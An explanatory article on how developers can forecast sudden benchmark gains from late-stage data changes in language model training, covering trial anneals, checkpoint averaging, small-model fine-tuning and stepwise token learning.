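It's doubtful how much of this carries over to benchmark scores. If the gain from new data didn't depend on the starting model, Dolmino should have helped all the OLMo 2 models about equally, but GSM8K rose by 43 points at 7B and by 23 at 32B. The test's ceiling explains some of that difference. Also, loss on a whole corpus averages over every word in it, while a mathematics score depends on a few decisive steps. If a problem takes five steps and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves 17% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 59%, although the loss on the whole text might hardly have changed.

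### Short trial anneals

The most direct way to predict a score is to run a small version of the late stage and look. With a control branch on the old data, a trial anneal gives a simple forecast:

estimated gain = score with new data − score with old data.

This addresses all four reasons for failure. The new mixture is present, both branches settle in the same way, the model trains on the format, and the result reflects how well this data suits this model.

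A trial is shorter than the real stage, so the forecast still needs extrapolation. The Databricks runs of different lengths show how well that might work. The forecast in the table uses only the runs with 50 and 100 billion tokens of the late mixture and assumes that the next doubling adds as many points as the last.

| Test | Old mixture throughout | Forecast for 200 billion tokens of the late mixture | Measured |
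|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.71 | 24.0 | 22.97 |
| HumanEval | 17.23 | 22.3 | 23.40 |
| MMLU | 35.69 | 46.2 | 42.59 |
| Average of the test categories | 35.37 | 39.3 | 39.32 |

The forecast is off by about 1 point on GSM8K and HumanEval, whereas a perfect forecast for the old mixture would have been off by 8.3 and 6.2 points. It does worse on MMLU, where the gain had already levelled off, but still halves the error. The near-perfect average is probably luck. The test was also done in hindsight, because Blakeney and colleagues branched the shorter runs at 950 and 900 billion tokens, later than they branched the run being forecast. A real test would need to start from an earlier checkpoint.

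A single short trial would have underestimated the GSM8K gain, because with 50 billion tokens the model had gained only 2.3 of the eventual 8.3 points. Trials of two different lengths are much better than one, because the slope between them shows whether the score is still rising.

Some jumps need far less text. In the OLMo 2 trials, the small mathematics collection brought the 7B model close to its final GSM8K score with less than 2 billion tokens. Walsh and colleagues ran these trials to choose data, not to make forecasts, but anyone who saw the results could have predicted most of a 43-point jump using a tiny fraction of the compute needed for mid-training.

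Trial anneals can still overrate data for a much larger model, as in Meta's case, or miss a later decline. LLM-jp's longest fixed-rate run ended with almost none of the GSM8K gain of the shortest one, so extrapolating from the early rise would have given a very inaccurate forecast. No short trial could have revealed the decline, but regular tests during the long run would have.

Noise is another problem, especially with small models. To address it, Ettinger and colleagues built a test suite for Olmo 3 in which they average over groups of related tests, use substitute measures where small models would score at chance, and either add questions to noisy tests or drop those tests. After trials of single sources, they also ran full-length tests of whole mixtures and checked how well the resulting models responded to post-training. A forecast that adds up the gains from separate trials would miss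 the tradeoffs between sources, which must share a fixed number of tokens.

### Merging checkpoints to monitor a run

A trial anneal takes extra training, but averaging saved checkpoints takes almost none. If a developer saves a checkpoint every τ updates, the plain average of the last n at update t is

θ̄ₜ = (θₜ + θₜ₋τ + … + θₜ₋₍ₙ₋₁₎τ)/n.

*Extra-Merge* (2026) treats the equal-weight average of checkpoints, θ̄ₜ, as the standard baseline, citing evidence that equal weights work better in pretraining than weights that favour recent checkpoints. Evaluating θ̄ₜ during training estimates what the model would score after learning rate decay, while the main run continues at a constant learning rate.

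*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this estimate by training two branches for another 250 billion tokens each, one with a constant learning rate and one with a decaying rate. Early on, averaging the constant-rate branch's checkpoints gave a clearly better model than the decaying branch, whose rate was presumably still fairly high. The paper concludes that averaging can match a decayed model and so speeds up validation. The Ling-mini comparisons at five points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens support this conclusion.

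Developers can also choose the weights to imitate a particular decay. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the desired shares of the learning rate after each checkpoint, Tian and colleagues show that the weight of checkpoint j should be

cⱼ = wⱼ − wⱼ₊₁.

The last checkpoint gets the final share, and the starting one gets 1 − w₁. If a decay immediately halves the learning rate, the starting checkpoint therefore gets half the total weight. In their experiments, the stretch of training covered by the average mattered more than the number of checkpoints or their spacing. A forecast for a 100-billion-token decay should therefore average checkpoints over about 100 billion tokens.

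Averaging checkpoints doesn't exactly match a real learning-rate decay. Averaging the two mid-trained Olmo 3 32B models also raised their mathematics scores, so it can do more than remove the effect of a high learning rate. Checkpoints merged before the switch contain nothing from the new data, so they give a cleaner baseline for measuring a jump but can't predict one that comes from a change of mixture. Merged checkpoints are more useful after the switch, because a developer can see within a few checkpoints how quickly scores are rising and stop if they begin to fall.

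### Fine-tuning small models to forecast take-off

Benchmarks where scores stay at chance for a long stretch need another approach. Fine-tuning on the task lowers the model size at which scores start to rise, so it can reveal differences among models that would otherwise all score at chance.

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues turned this kind of shift into a forecasting method. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of task data and fitted a curve showing how the take-off point moves with the amount of data. They then extended the curve back to no fine-tuning to estimate when a model will take off with ordinary few-shot prompts. They checked the method on tests including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger models had already taken off. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much training compute would take off.

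A factor of four is modest, since it is only one doubling of both parameters and tokens. The method also forecasts when take-off will happen with the usual pretraining data, which is slightly different from predicting a late-stage jump. For that, the fine-tuned score itself may be more informative. If a model scores 27% on MMLU with a few-shot prompt and 40% after brief fine-tuning on questions from other tests, a late mixture full of questions and answers will probably raise its score a lot. OLMo 2 1B would have been a good candidate for this check.

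On GSM8K, where fine-tuning may also teach arithmetic, the forecast depends on fine-tuning on data similar to the planned mixture. That makes the fine-tuning run nearly a trial anneal.

### Smooth loss curves and stepwise learning

The smooth loss curve is part of the reason why jumps come as a surprise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked beneath that curve by following the loss on individual tokens in fixed passages of text. For many tokens, the loss stays high for a long time, falls within a fairly short period and then stays low. They describe this with an S-shaped curve:

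ℓᵢ(a) ≈ ℓᵢ,after + Δᵢ·[1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here a is the amount of training so far, τᵢ is the point at which the model learns token i, Δᵢ is the size of the drop, and λᵢ is its steepness. The drops have similar shapes but happen at very different times. Many happen early and fewer and fewer happen later, so their sum is a smooth curve that flattens out, even though hardly any single token follows such a curve.

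The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 300 billion tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave every token the same average drop, kept only the differences in timing, and reconstructed how fast the overall loss fell. This also worked in more than 100 runs with different training lengths and model sizes, up to 6 billion parameters. When they repeated the analysis on small models with other data mixtures and tokenisers, the reconstruction explained 95% to 99% of the variation in how fast the loss fell.

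The order of learning matters for benchmark jumps. On average, the model learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages first, then those in mathematics and factual text, and finally those in explicit reasoning, questions with answers, and code. It also learned rare tokens and tokens that depend on a long context late. These late groups are similar to what developers add in mid-training. A model near the end of pretraining may therefore still be learning this material, and training on more of it would speed up that learning. The average loss gives little warning of a jump, because at any moment the loss is falling sharply on only a small share of tokens.

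Estimated learning times can also guide the choice of data. In one experiment, the researchers estimated these times with a 290-million-parameter model and gave more weight to documents with many tokens that the model was due to learn in the next 1,800 updates. Validation loss then fell about 11% faster. Repeatedly adjusting the mixture during training produced a similar gain.

They looked more closely at how the best choice of data changes during training, using artificial arithmetic problems with 1 to 10 operations. They ordered the problems by when a reference run of 400,000 updates learned them, then resumed training from three checkpoints, giving more weight to one part of that order at a time. Problems that the reference run had learned soon after the checkpoint helped most, and those far ahead or far behind helped little, so the most useful problems came later in the order as training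 went on. Moving 10 percentage points of the mixture to the best group let the model reach its target 2.3 times as fast from the first checkpoint and 5.6 times as fast from the last.

If the same is true of ordinary text, the result of a trial anneal becomes less reliable as training continues. Data that did nothing for a checkpoint at 1 trillion tokens might help a good deal at 5 trillion, so developers should run trials close to the planned switch. This can be true even though Wang, Tissue and colleagues found that new data has the same effect from any checkpoint. They measured the average loss on a whole corpus, which may fall by the same amount at different times because of different tokens.

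The evidence for a moving optimum is much weaker in real text than in arithmetic, where each example has a single answer and a known level of difficulty. The gain in natural language was only 11%. Stepwise learning of tokens makes a sudden rise in a benchmark score more plausible, but Wang, Yang and colleagues measured loss throughout and did not link the learning of particular tokens to a rise on GSM8K or any other test.

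### Jumps that are hard to predict and jumps that nobody measured

Most of the surprise in these cases comes from missing information rather than erratic learning. An outsider who sees only earlier scores doesn't know whether the developers will add mathematics data, how much of it will resemble GSM8K, or when the learning rate will fall. No analysis of the checkpoint can reveal the developers' decisions. If the developers haven't yet written or generated the data, they can't know the result either.

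Knowing the mixture makes the jump much easier to predict. A forecaster who had read the Dolmino recipe could have expected a large gain on GSM8K and a small one on code, because most of the mathematics data imitates GSM8K and there is hardly any code. With access to the checkpoint, the forecaster could also have run one short anneal to estimate roughly how many points the model would gain. The OLMo 2 jump was therefore predictable in practice, though not from the score of 24.1% before mid-training.

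Even the developers' forecasts are uncertain. Separate runs with the same settings end a few points apart, which is enough to make a forecast of a 3-point gain unreliable, but not a forecast of a 30-point gain. Whether results from small models hold for very large ones is poorly tested. Scores right after the anneal may also understate the value of the data, as with the science text for Llama 3.1 8B. To forecast the finished model's scores, a developer would also have to put the trial branches through a short version of post-training.
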